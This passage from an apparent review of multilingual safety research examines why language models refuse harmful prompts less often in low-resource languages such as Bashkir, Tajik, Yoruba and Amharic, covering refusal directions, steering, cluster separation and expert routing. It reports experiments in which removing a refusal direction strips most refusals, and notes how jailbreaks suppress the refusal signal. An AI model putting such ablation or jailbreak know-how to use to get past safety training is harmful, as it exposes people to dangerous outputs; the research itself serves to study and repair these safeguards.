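Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (confidence interval 68.2% to 75.5%), eliminating 63% of the refusals. The model had originally refused three quarters of the Belarusian prompts, so a ceiling effect is not a concern. The Tajik direction also eliminated 30% of refusals in English, and the Bashkir direction eliminated about a quarter of those in Belarusian. Measured by the share of refusals eliminated, the Tajik direction transfers to Belarusian slightly better than the Belarusian direction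 transfers to Tajik.

Some of that effect could come from damage to the model. General tests like those Wang and colleagues ran on Llama would show whether removing the Tajik direction harms Qwen. Until someone runs them, the Tajik direction is best described as transferring partially and unevenly.

There is also little evidence for a smooth gradient. Ivanova's four source languages have compliance rates of 4.9%, 24.7%, 87.9% and 92.0%. Yoruba, at 61.5%, would have helped fill the gap in the middle, but she used it only as a target. With these sources, a gradual decline would look much the same as a sudden drop somewhere between 25% and 88%.

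### Adding the English direction

Ivanova also added the English direction to see whether it could produce refusals. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 24.7% to 1% in Belarusian, from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 43% in Tajik. She says the effect was weakest in Tajik, and takes the results as a sign that the English direction has limited effect in languages the model represents poorly.

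But Tajik also had the highest starting rate. Dividing each fall by the starting rate, an adjustment similar to her own correction, gives 96% for Belarusian and 53% for both Bashkir and Tajik. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba also fell by about half in the original study. The English direction therefore turned roughly half of the model's non-refusals into refusals in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba. This effect is much smaller than in Belarusian, but still large for a direction that supposedly does not belong to these languages.

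Like the original test, this one used only harmful prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal.

### Is the direction absent, noisy or in another layer?

Wang and colleagues explained transfer by showing that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. Ivanova found this only for Belarusian. At layer 30, where she computed the English direction, the Bashkir and English directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged from the English one.

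Removing the English direction eliminated most refusals on Bashkir and Tajik prompts, and adding it created many new ones, so the model does have a direction that controls refusal in these languages. The universal hypothesis does not require a separate Bashkir or Tajik direction, and the model may not have one. However, averaging Bashkir or Tajik prompts does not recover the shared direction.

The averages may simply be too noisy. Like Wang and colleagues, Ivanova averaged only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the model was inclined to refuse them about as often as it refused the test prompts, some 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, compared with nearly 200 in Belarusian. (The filter looks only at how a reply is likely to begin, so the real numbers may differ.)

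Samples that small can produce unreliable vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely from one sample to the next, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The behaviours were mostly matters of personality and opinion, tested with English multiple-choice questions, so the exact numbers may not apply to refusal.

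Aziz and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from six low-resource languages. For each language, they computed a direction from a few prompts in that language and used it to classify other prompts as harmful or harmless. This local direction usually did worse than one computed from high-resource languages, with its threshold adjusted using the same few prompts. The local directions improved with more prompts, as one would expect if the directions existed but the estimates were noisy. However, these were harmfulness directions, computed without discarding the prompts that the model would answer.

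Sampling noise alone is still an unlikely explanation for a cosine of −0.01. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random error is almost at right angles to the true direction. If the error is ν times as long as the true direction, the cosine between the estimate and the truth is therefore about

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + ν²)

Suppose ν is 0.5 with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, so the cosine is 0.89. Cutting the harmful prompts to 30 makes the error about 1.6 times as long, which raises ν to 0.8 but lowers the cosine only to 0.78. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is also a fifth as long in Bashkir as in English, ν rises to 4 and the cosine falls to 0.24. These figures are invented, but they show that a small sample causes a large drop in the cosine only when the signal is also weak, and that even the two together may not explain the whole drop.

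The sample may also be unrepresentative, though nobody has checked this. A model that refuses only one Bashkir prompt in eight may be reacting to whatever it recognises, such as Russian loanwords. The average would then partly reflect those words, and collecting more prompts of the same kind would not correct it.

Two studies of steering vectors suggest a way to diagnose a poor direction. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the activation differences within pairs of examples point the same way, and when the two groups of activations overlap less along the resulting direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures agreement by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of their mean. The ratio is 1 if two differences are both (3, 0), but 1.41 if they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), because their mean, (1.5, 1.5),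 is shorter. A high ratio in Bashkir would show that the differences point in different directions. PolyRefuse does not pair its harmful and harmless prompts, so the test would need new data.

The remaining possibility is that the direction sits in another layer. When Ivanova compared the directions at every layer, the similarity between Bashkir and English peaked at layers 35 to 40, later than the layer used for English. For Tajik, it peaked earlier, at layers 20 to 25. She concludes that the model encodes a signal relevant to refusal in these languages, but at a different depth. This would make the low silhouette scores less informative, because she measured them at layer 30.

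A peak in similarity is weak evidence by itself, because comparing noisy directions at dozens of layers and several token positions will produce a highest value somewhere. Ivanova's experiments do not show that a Bashkir direction taken from layers 35 to 40 controls refusal any better.

Results from other models also count against late layers as a general explanation. *Minionese* measured how well Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B separate harmful from harmless prompts in 18 languages. The ranking of the language groups was fixed by the middle layers, and lower-resource languages did not catch up later. In the group with the least data, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, the set of directions that encodes harmfulness was nearly at right angles to the English set. The study gives no sign that the missing signal usually appears in later layers. However, it does not cover Bashkir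 or Tajik, and a refusal direction can still shift between layers even when a model separates harm poorly at all of them.

Noise combined with a weak signal seems the most likely explanation for Tajik, whose direction does have some effect in other languages. Bashkir is harder to explain, because removing its direction increased refusals in two languages. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Persian, checked the translations and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

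Resources and safety also vary together in these languages, so the results do not show which one matters. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful prompts in Persian, while Ivanova's larger Qwen model refused 8% in Tajik. The studies used different judges, but that would hardly explain such a large gap between two languages whose speakers largely understand each other. The comparison suggests that the amount of training text in a particular language and script probably matters more than how closely the language is related to a well-resourced one.

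### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues go further than Ivanova and argue that their results refute a fully universal representation of harm. They built a dataset called LoDNA from an existing set of English questions that a model should not answer. Each question appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, in a literal and a culturally adapted version. The literal version is a machine translation that native speakers corrected. For the adapted version, those speakers rephrased the question as people in their community would put it.

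In each language, the team subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones, and compared the result with the English refusal direction at layer 16. Their main measure is the retained component:

retained = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

This equals 100 times the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by the length of the second divided by the length of the first. A language therefore scores low if its direction points elsewhere, if its harmful and safe prompts lie close together, or both. These are the percentages for three models, with the literal version first:

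| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and about half are negative. Cultural adaptation made little difference. Within each language, the cosine between the literal and adapted directions ranged from 0.95 to 0.996.

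These numbers appear to count against the universal hypothesis much more than Ivanova's do, but the safe prompts came from a different dataset in almost every language. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of parallel sentences for translation, and the others from general instruction data. Each direction therefore reflects differences in topic, length and style as well as harm, and those differences vary by language.

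In the previous section's derivation, the language part cancels and leaves H − S in every language, but only if S represents the same harmless content in each. If the harmless content differs, the directions can diverge even in a model that treats harm identically in every language. This mismatch also makes the directions for the literal and adapted versions more similar, because the team subtracted the same safe average from both. In PolyRefuse, the differences in topic and style are the same in every language, which has the opposite effect of making the directions look too similar across languages.

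The choice of prompts may well explain a conflict between studies. Aziz and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic, using translations of one set of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones along a direction from high-resource languages in all four model-language pairs. Oppong and colleagues obtained a negative retained component for the literal prompts in three of the same four pairs, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. The studies also used different layers, and one pooled ten languages while the other used only English, but unmatched prompts are the most obvious reason for the opposite signs.

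The team's evidence on behaviour is indirect. They judged automated scoring of replies too unreliable in these languages, so they calculated how likely each model was to produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases. The average probability was about 1%, but they give no English figure for comparison, and a model can refuse without using a listed phrase. Aziz and colleagues counted actual refusals and found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili.

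Some of the failures had nothing to do with safety. Qwen misidentified Twi questions as Wolof and answered them in French, and Mistral replied to Amharic with strings that were not words. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that the way models tokenize Amharic probably distorts their measurements.

They also say that their evidence is correlational, because they measured where activations lie and did not add or remove any direction. A low retained component does not show that the English direction has no influence on a language. In Ivanova's experiments, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one, so Bashkir's retained component would have been about zero, yet adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir by more than half.

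### What would separate the two views

The universal and graded views agree that a direction computed from English affects refusal well beyond English, and that a language in which the model rarely refuses is a poor source of directions. Wang and colleagues had already reported that Yoruba was a poor source, and so limited their claim to safety-aligned languages.

The universal and graded views differ on why some languages, such as Tajik, are poor sources for the refusal direction. If the universal view extends to these languages, Tajik prompts activate the same direction as English ones, but too weakly or too rarely for an average to find it. If universality is a matter of degree, the model's refusals in Tajik depend partly on something else, and even a perfect estimate of the Tajik direction would differ from the English one.

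An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of refused prompts within each language. Researchers could compute the English direction from many samples of only 20 or 30 refused prompts and see whether it becomes as erratic as the Tajik one. They could also write enough new Tajik prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, to collect several hundred refusals, then recompute the Tajik direction at every layer. If the refusal direction is universal, the Tajik direction should move towards the English one as the sample grows, and adding it should begin to produce refusals in other languages. If universality is a matter of degree, the Tajik direction should stabilise but remain different from the English one.

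## The view that models fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts

A model refuses a prompt only if the prompt's activation falls in the refusal region, the range of activations that lead to refusal. Harmful prompts in some languages may miss this region even if all languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues think many miss it because models do not clearly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) reached a similar view by comparing models before and after safety training.

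If poor separation is the main cause, it limits what steering can do. Where the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, steering strong enough to make it refuse the harmful ones will also make it refuse some of the harmless ones.

### Plots and silhouette scores

An activation contains thousands of numbers, too many to plot directly, so Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They plotted prompts along the top two directions, at the layer where they had extracted the refusal direction. In English, harmful and harmless prompts form two distinct clusters. In the other languages, the clusters are less distinct, most visibly in Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful prompts that a model answered always lie between the two clusters, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model struggles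 to classify them.

The position of those prompts is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. A model answers harmful prompts that fall short of the refusal region, so these prompts will tend to lie on the harmless side of the refused ones, whatever the cause. They also lie next to the harmless cluster, but they would lie inside it if the model could not distinguish them from harmless prompts at all.

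Wang and colleagues also computed silhouette scores. For a single prompt, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b is its average distance to the prompts in the other group. A harmful prompt that is on average 4 units from other harmful prompts and 8 from harmless ones scores (8 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. If the harmful prompts are more scattered and a rises to 6, the score falls to 0.25. The score for a language is the average over all its prompts.

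This table gives the silhouette scores for six languages, with the compliance rate in per cent in brackets:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 (1.9) | 0.389 (9.6) | 0.306 (0.4) |
| Yoruba | 0.317 (82.9) | 0.288 (74.0) | 0.230 (56.6) |
| Korean | 0.253 (29.2) | 0.223 (23.4) | 0.287 (7.9) |
| Thai | 0.241 (10.0) | 0.214 (21.0) | 0.276 (4.5) |
| Chinese | 0.227 (11.9) | 0.196 (14.9) | 0.283 (3.1) |
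| German | 0.218 (3.5) | 0.241 (13.5) | 0.288 (1.4) |

English has the highest score in every model. Gemma, which refuses most reliably outside English, also has the smallest differences between English and the other languages. Both results fit the explanation, but the Yoruba results do not, at least in Llama and Qwen.

### Moving prompts between the two outcomes

To check whether these positions affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts it had refused and on those it had answered. They then shifted activations along this difference in six languages. Shifting answered prompts toward the refused ones made each model refuse at least three quarters of them in every language, and all of them in eight of the 18 model-language combinations. Shifting refused prompts the other way made the models answer some of them, but the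 share varied widely.

The position of a prompt therefore influences whether the model refuses. The experiment does not show why the answered prompts were in the wrong place, because shifting them toward the refusal region should make refusal more likely whether or not they overlap with harmless prompts. It also left out Yoruba, the language in which all three models complied most often. In the safer languages, the average for answered prompts is based on very few examples. Gemma answered only 1.4% of harmful German prompts, about eight of the 572 in the test set.

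### Before and after safety training

Verma and Bharadwaj, at LG's AI laboratory in Toronto, asked where the separation comes from. They ran 5,000 sentences in each of English, Hindi, Chinese and German, half of them toxic, through seven models and recorded the activations in the last layer. For six of the models, they could compare the finished model with an earlier version that had not had safety training.

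The effect was largest in Llama-2-7B. In English, the difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences accounted for 0.81% of the variation in a two-dimensional plot before training and 61.20% afterward. The share rose by only 26.85 percentage points in German, 19.98 in Hindi and 10.09 in Chinese. The two dimensions captured about half of the variation in the activations, so Verma and Bharadwaj used ten for their other measurements. These are the silhouette scores before and after training:

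| Model | English | Hindi | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 → 0.32 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
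| Gemma-3-12B | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.13 |

(Llama-Guard-3 is a safety classifier, not a chat model. The seventh model, Phi-4, has no public earlier version. Its scores after training were 0.37, 0.29, 0.00 and 0.15.)

Training improved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts most in English in every model, and sometimes made it worse in Hindi. In Gemma-3, the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less, rose from 0.21 to 1.16 for English but fell from 1.24 to 0.39 for Hindi.

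A harder test paired toxic sentences with lightly edited harmless versions, which often differed by a word or two. After training, Llama-2 still separated the pairs in English, but in Hindi it showed no clear difference between them either before or after training.

This is good evidence that training reshapes a model's activations mainly for English, but much weaker evidence about refusal, because toxic language and harmful requests are different things. A politely worded request for help with fraud contains no toxic language, and an insult may not ask for anything. Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 barely separate toxic from non-toxic Chinese sentences, with scores of 0.01 to 0.02, yet the same three models refused between 85% and 97% of harmful Chinese prompts in Wang and colleagues' tests.

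Some of the Hindi results probably come from the data. Before safety training, Llama-3.1 separated toxic from non-toxic sentences far better in Hindi than in English, which is unlikely to reflect a better grasp of harm in Hindi. The two sets of Hindi sentences may differ more in style or source. Verma and Bharadwaj also attribute the changes to preference tuning, the stage in which people compare replies. But the earlier versions they used had only been pretrained, so the changes could come from any later stage, including fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

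### The problem of Yoruba

On Llama, harmful and harmless prompts are better separated in Yoruba (silhouette score 0.317) than in German (0.218), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Across the five non-English languages in the table, Llama's compliance rises with the silhouette score, except that Thai and Chinese swap places. If poor separation explained compliance, compliance would fall as the score rises. Qwen shows no clear pattern, and Yoruba again has the highest score outside English. Gemma is the only model in which Yoruba has both the lowest score and the highest compliance.

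Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba prompts are "compact but poorly-separated", so their score is moderate even though the model is unsafe. The formula allows this. If harmful Yoruba prompts are on average 2 units from each other and 3 from harmless ones, they score 0.33. If the German distances are 7 and 9, the German prompts score 0.22, although they are three times as far from the harmless ones. (These distances are invented, and Wang and colleagues don't report compactness and separation as separate figures.)

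The reply explains the number but weakens Wang and colleagues' argument. If compactness can raise the score without making the model any safer, it may also be partly responsible for the high English scores, so the table no longer supports their claim. More importantly, two tight clusters can be easy to tell apart even when they lie close together. Harmful and harmless prompts would then differ, but not by enough to carry the harmful ones into the refusal region. That is a different explanation of the failures, even if both involve clusters that are "poorly separated".

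A better defence is that the Yoruba score may not measure harm. PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and phrasing, which a model that understands little Yoruba could still pick up. The *Minionese* benchmark largely avoids this problem because each harmless prompt is a harmful one with the harmful phrases replaced, checked to keep the same length and sentence structure. *Minionese* reports that silhouette scores on these pairs stay high in well-resourced languages and decline in those with less data. In Guaraní they are around zero or negative at every layer of all three models, including Llama. The models separate the prompts less well in Swahili than in Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, the other languages in its group, and they comply unusually often in Swahili.

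Other results also support the explanation better than Llama's do. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, silhouette scores broadly track compliance, and Ivanova measured a score of only 0.085 for Yoruba. Weak separation therefore seems to be a problem in the languages with the least data, but it does not explain the ranking of Wang and colleagues' languages, most of which have plenty of data.

### Separable but displaced

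The silhouette score also has a limitation that better data would not fix. It depends only on the distances between prompts, so it stays the same if every activation in a language shifts by the same amount or if all the distances shrink in proportion. But either change can move harmful prompts out of the refusal region, as in languages A and B earlier.

The next table extends the toy example from the first section, in which the model refused any prompt that scored above 5. The silhouette scores here use only the projection scores along the refusal direction:

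| Case | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts refused | Shift that would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 7.4 | 2, 2.4 | 0.92 | 2 of 2 | none needed |
| Displaced | 4, 4.4 | −1, −0.6 | 0.92 | 0 of 2 | add 3 |
| Shrunk | 3.5, 3.7 | 1, 1.2 | 0.92 | 0 of 2 | add 2.5 |
| Overlapping | 6, 3 | 2, 4 | −0.18 | 1 of 2 | no shift works |

In the displaced and shrunk cases, the model fails completely even though the silhouette score is as high as in English. In the overlapping case, refusing the second harmful prompt would require adding more than 2, which would also raise the harmless prompt at 4 above 5. Only the overlapping case fits the claim that the model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

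Real activations are harder to interpret because the silhouette score counts distances in every dimension, and most dimensions may have nothing to do with refusal. Two clusters can therefore be far apart in dimensions that don't affect refusal, or look mixed overall but differ clearly along the direction that does. Aziz and colleagues call the overlap explanation "incomplete". They found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages usually remained distinguishable along a shared direction but scored lower on it.

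Wang and colleagues concede part of this point. They measured activations at the layer where the refusal direction works best, and they call their analysis "downstream" because a model must detect harm before it can refuse. A model might represent the harm in a Korean prompt clearly at an earlier layer but pass only a weak signal to the refusal layer, where the clusters would then look poorly separated.

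### Improving how models represent harm

Those who hold this view want models to separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. Wang and colleagues propose no method, but Verma and Bharadwaj call for fine-tuning in each language, using human preferences collected in that language where possible and synthetic methods to transfer safety from English where not. *Minionese* supports the same approach for languages such as Yoruba and Guaraní, where even the main refusal direction barely separated harmful from harmless prompts. It concludes that repairs must improve how models detect harm, not refusal itself.

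*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns the recommendation into a training method. The paper measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in each language. How far this distance fell short of the one in English correlated strongly with how often harmful prompts succeeded. The method uses the shortfall as a training signal for each example, to teach the model to separate prompts in other languages as well as it does in English. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of harmful prompts in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, while preserving the models' general multilingual abilities.

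The correlation is more persuasive than the silhouette scores, partly because it concerns low-resource languages, where weak separation is most plausible. The training succeeded, so the recommendation can work, but this does not establish that overlap caused the failures. Training that moves harmful prompts away from harmless ones can also move them into the refusal region, so it could fix refusals in a language whose harmful prompts were displaced rather than overlapping with harmless ones. A developer might not need to retrain the model for such a language.

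## The view that models recognise harm but do not act on it

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, the reply alone does not show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. On the second view, the model's activations already distinguish harmful Khmer prompts from harmless ones, but this distinction fails to trigger a refusal. "Recognise" here means only that a simple calculation on the activations can pick out the harmful prompts, not that the model understands why they are harmful.

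### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

This view requires harmfulness and refusal to be separable inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for both in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the template markers that follow it.

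Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so most prompts cannot show whether an activation reflects harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used those prompts only to locate a harmful and a harmless cluster, and then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, the activations reflected harm. Harmful prompts that the model went on to answer lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless prompts that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. A few tokens later, at the last template marker, the activations reflected what the model was about to do. The harmful prompts it answered lay with the other answered prompts, and the harmless prompts it refused lay with the other refusals.

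The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction. Yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so we cannot distinguish the two directions by this kind of steering.

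In a more precise test, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The first of these results is convincing, because a direction that merely promoted refusals would not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" to mean that the model still judged the cake harmless, but the refusal direction also led the model to answer "No" about a plainly harmful request, so it may promote the word "No" whatever the model judges. They accepted, in a reply to a reader of their online summary, that the direction may act shallowly, by producing words of refusal.

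The separation also helps to explain how some jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) work, because they lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A classifier that used only Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, managed 17.8%. Even training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal.

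These experiments are about jailbreaks and over-refusal, not translation, but a model could also recognise that a prompt in Khmer is harmful and still not refuse it. The models are older than those in most of the multilingual studies, although *HARC* (2026), a later paper on safety training, extracts the two directions in the same way from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Harm scores in 23 languages

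Aziz and colleagues looked for recognition without refusal across languages. The average refusal rates given earlier, 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, hide large differences. This table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused in the six low-resource languages, with the percentage for harmless prompts in brackets:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
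|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 (9.0) | 86.2 (1.0) | 38.6 (0.8) |
| Amharic | 4.4 (5.4) | 72.7 (14.4) | 9.8 (7.0) |
| Burmese | 29.5 (8.4) | 54.9 (3.8) | 40.2 (8.0) |
| Khmer | 31.1 (7.0) | 74.3 (5.4) | 44.8 (5.2) |
| Sinhala | 41.4 (11.6) | 67.0 (5.8) | 40.9 (4.8) |
| Yoruba | 43.5 (39.8) | 66.6 (30.4) | 20.8 (9.8) |

Qwen refused harmful Amharic prompts slightly less often than harmless ones, and in Yoruba it refused about 40% of each. From its replies alone, Qwen appears unable to distinguish the two kinds of prompt in either language.

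To test whether the models' activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from prompts in all ten high-resource languages. Removing this direction cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the refusals depended on it. They then scored prompts in the other 13 languages along the same direction.

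They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above 0.5. In several cases, the model separated the prompts well but refused few of the harmful ones.

This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the displaced case from the previous section's toy table, the harmful prompts score 4 and 4.4 and the harmless ones −1 and −0.6. Every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, but the model refuses neither harmful prompt because both score below its threshold of 5. In the overlapping case, the harmful prompts score 6 and 3 and the harmless ones 2 and 4. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible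 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, further from the range where the models refuse. A classification threshold chosen on high-resource prompts often worked badly on low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

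Consistent with this view, steering by adding the refusal direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate took stronger steering than in high-resource languages.

### Failures that a lower score does not explain

In a further experiment, Aziz and colleagues steered the models only on prompts that a small classifier had labelled harmful, then examined the harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse. For Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of these. For Qwen, it had missed only 32.2%, and the other 67.8% were correctly labelled but steering did not produce a refusal. Llama's remaining failures were split almost evenly between prompts the classifier missed and prompts where steering failed.

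The most striking case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts correctly, yet 52.1% of all harmful prompts received the push and still did not lead to a refusal. These prompts fit the description "recognised but not acted on" well, but a simple downward shift does not explain them, since the push should have compensated for it. The push may have been too small, or the harmfulness signal may be only weakly linked to refusal in Amharic. Some of these non-refusals may also be incoherent replies, because the judge counts garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines the request.

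The paper's title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, is stronger than its conclusion. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. Those failures could still arise because the information is present but degraded. With an AUC of 0.85, a harmless prompt scores higher than a harmful one in 15% of pairs, so a model that relied on such a score would make many mistakes at any threshold. Aziz and colleagues also say that some languages may still need training that improves how the model represents harm.

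### What the score measures

A high AUC may partly reflect the differences in topic and phrasing between PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built PolyRefuse, trained classifiers on the activations of several models. With Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on AdvBench's harmful prompts and Alpaca's harmless ones was 99.5% accurate. The team then replaced the harmful content of the AdvBench prompts with something innocent, such as baking bread, but kept the phrasing. The classifier still labelled most of these prompts harmful, and its accuracy fell to 20.6%. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when the innocent prompts were reworded, which shows that the classifier had mostly learned how AdvBench's harmful prompts were phrased.

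PolyRefuse draws partly on AdvBench and Alpaca, so phrasing could also account for some of the separation that Aziz and colleagues measured. Their direction must capture more than phrasing, because removing it prevents refusals in high-resource languages. But it may combine harm with phrasing, and in Amharic phrasing might account for much of the separation.

Aziz and colleagues also tested classifiers on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers. The best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 0.933, which makes machine translation a less likely explanation for the result. Differences in phrasing could still explain it, because MultiJail has no harmless prompts and they took those from PolyRefuse.

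The matched prompt pairs in *Minionese* provide a better check. Harm was still easy to decode in languages such as Turkish and Hindi, even where the signal was too weak to trigger refusal, but decoding fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

The "harmfulness direction" may also be misnamed, because it may mix harmfulness with refusal. Aziz and colleagues read activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they reflect the coming response more than the harm. Models also refuse most harmful prompts in high-resource languages, so an average over those prompts is largely an average over refusals. A harmful Amharic prompt with a fairly high score might therefore carry a clear harmfulness signal, or a refusal signal too weak to change the reply.

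### From harm to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan tried to find where the step from recognising harm to refusing fails in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, each layer has a single network that processes every token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Sarvam-30B has 19 layers. In all but the first, the router chooses six of 128 experts for each token, and a shared expert is always active.

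The harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages are nearly parallel in the middle layers of this network (cosine about 0.90). These layers also contain the least information about which language a prompt is in. A classifier could identify the language from the activations with 99.6% accuracy near the start of the network and 96% at the end, but only 40% at layer 11. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

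The change that produces a refusal comes later. The average difference between the activations behind refusing and complying replies had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Not all of this growth concerns refusal, because activations in the last layer are unusually large anyway. At every layer, the difference was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. A model could therefore represent harm similarly in every language but refuse less reliably in languages where the later step works less well.

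Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap in Sarvam-30B "is not a detection failure", but judging by their own figures, how strongly the model represents harm seems to have some bearing on whether it refuses. The difference vector between harmful and harmless prompts is much longer in English than in the Indian languages, and classifiers detect harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. Refusals also scored higher along the harmfulness direction than compliant replies, by up to 0.95 standard deviations in the middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan call this signal weak, but a difference of that size is large by the usual conventions.

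### Different experts for different languages

The later step may depend on language because of the experts. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a prompt was harmful. They then measured the overlap between the English list and each Indian language's list by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list. At layer 11, the average overlap was 0.43, or about six shared experts out of ten (6 / 14 = 0.43). At the last layer, it was 0.03, and English shared at most two experts with any Indian language. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.04.

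Kompella and Mahajan offer this as a "candidate mechanism" for the gap. Part of the pattern is normal for such models, since Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that ordinary text in different languages also goes to similar experts in the middle layers and different ones in the last layers. However, routing by language does not seem to explain the whole fall, because when Kompella and Mahajan listed experts by their relation to the category of harm instead of to harm itself, the last-layer overlap was 0.117, nearly three times the chance level.

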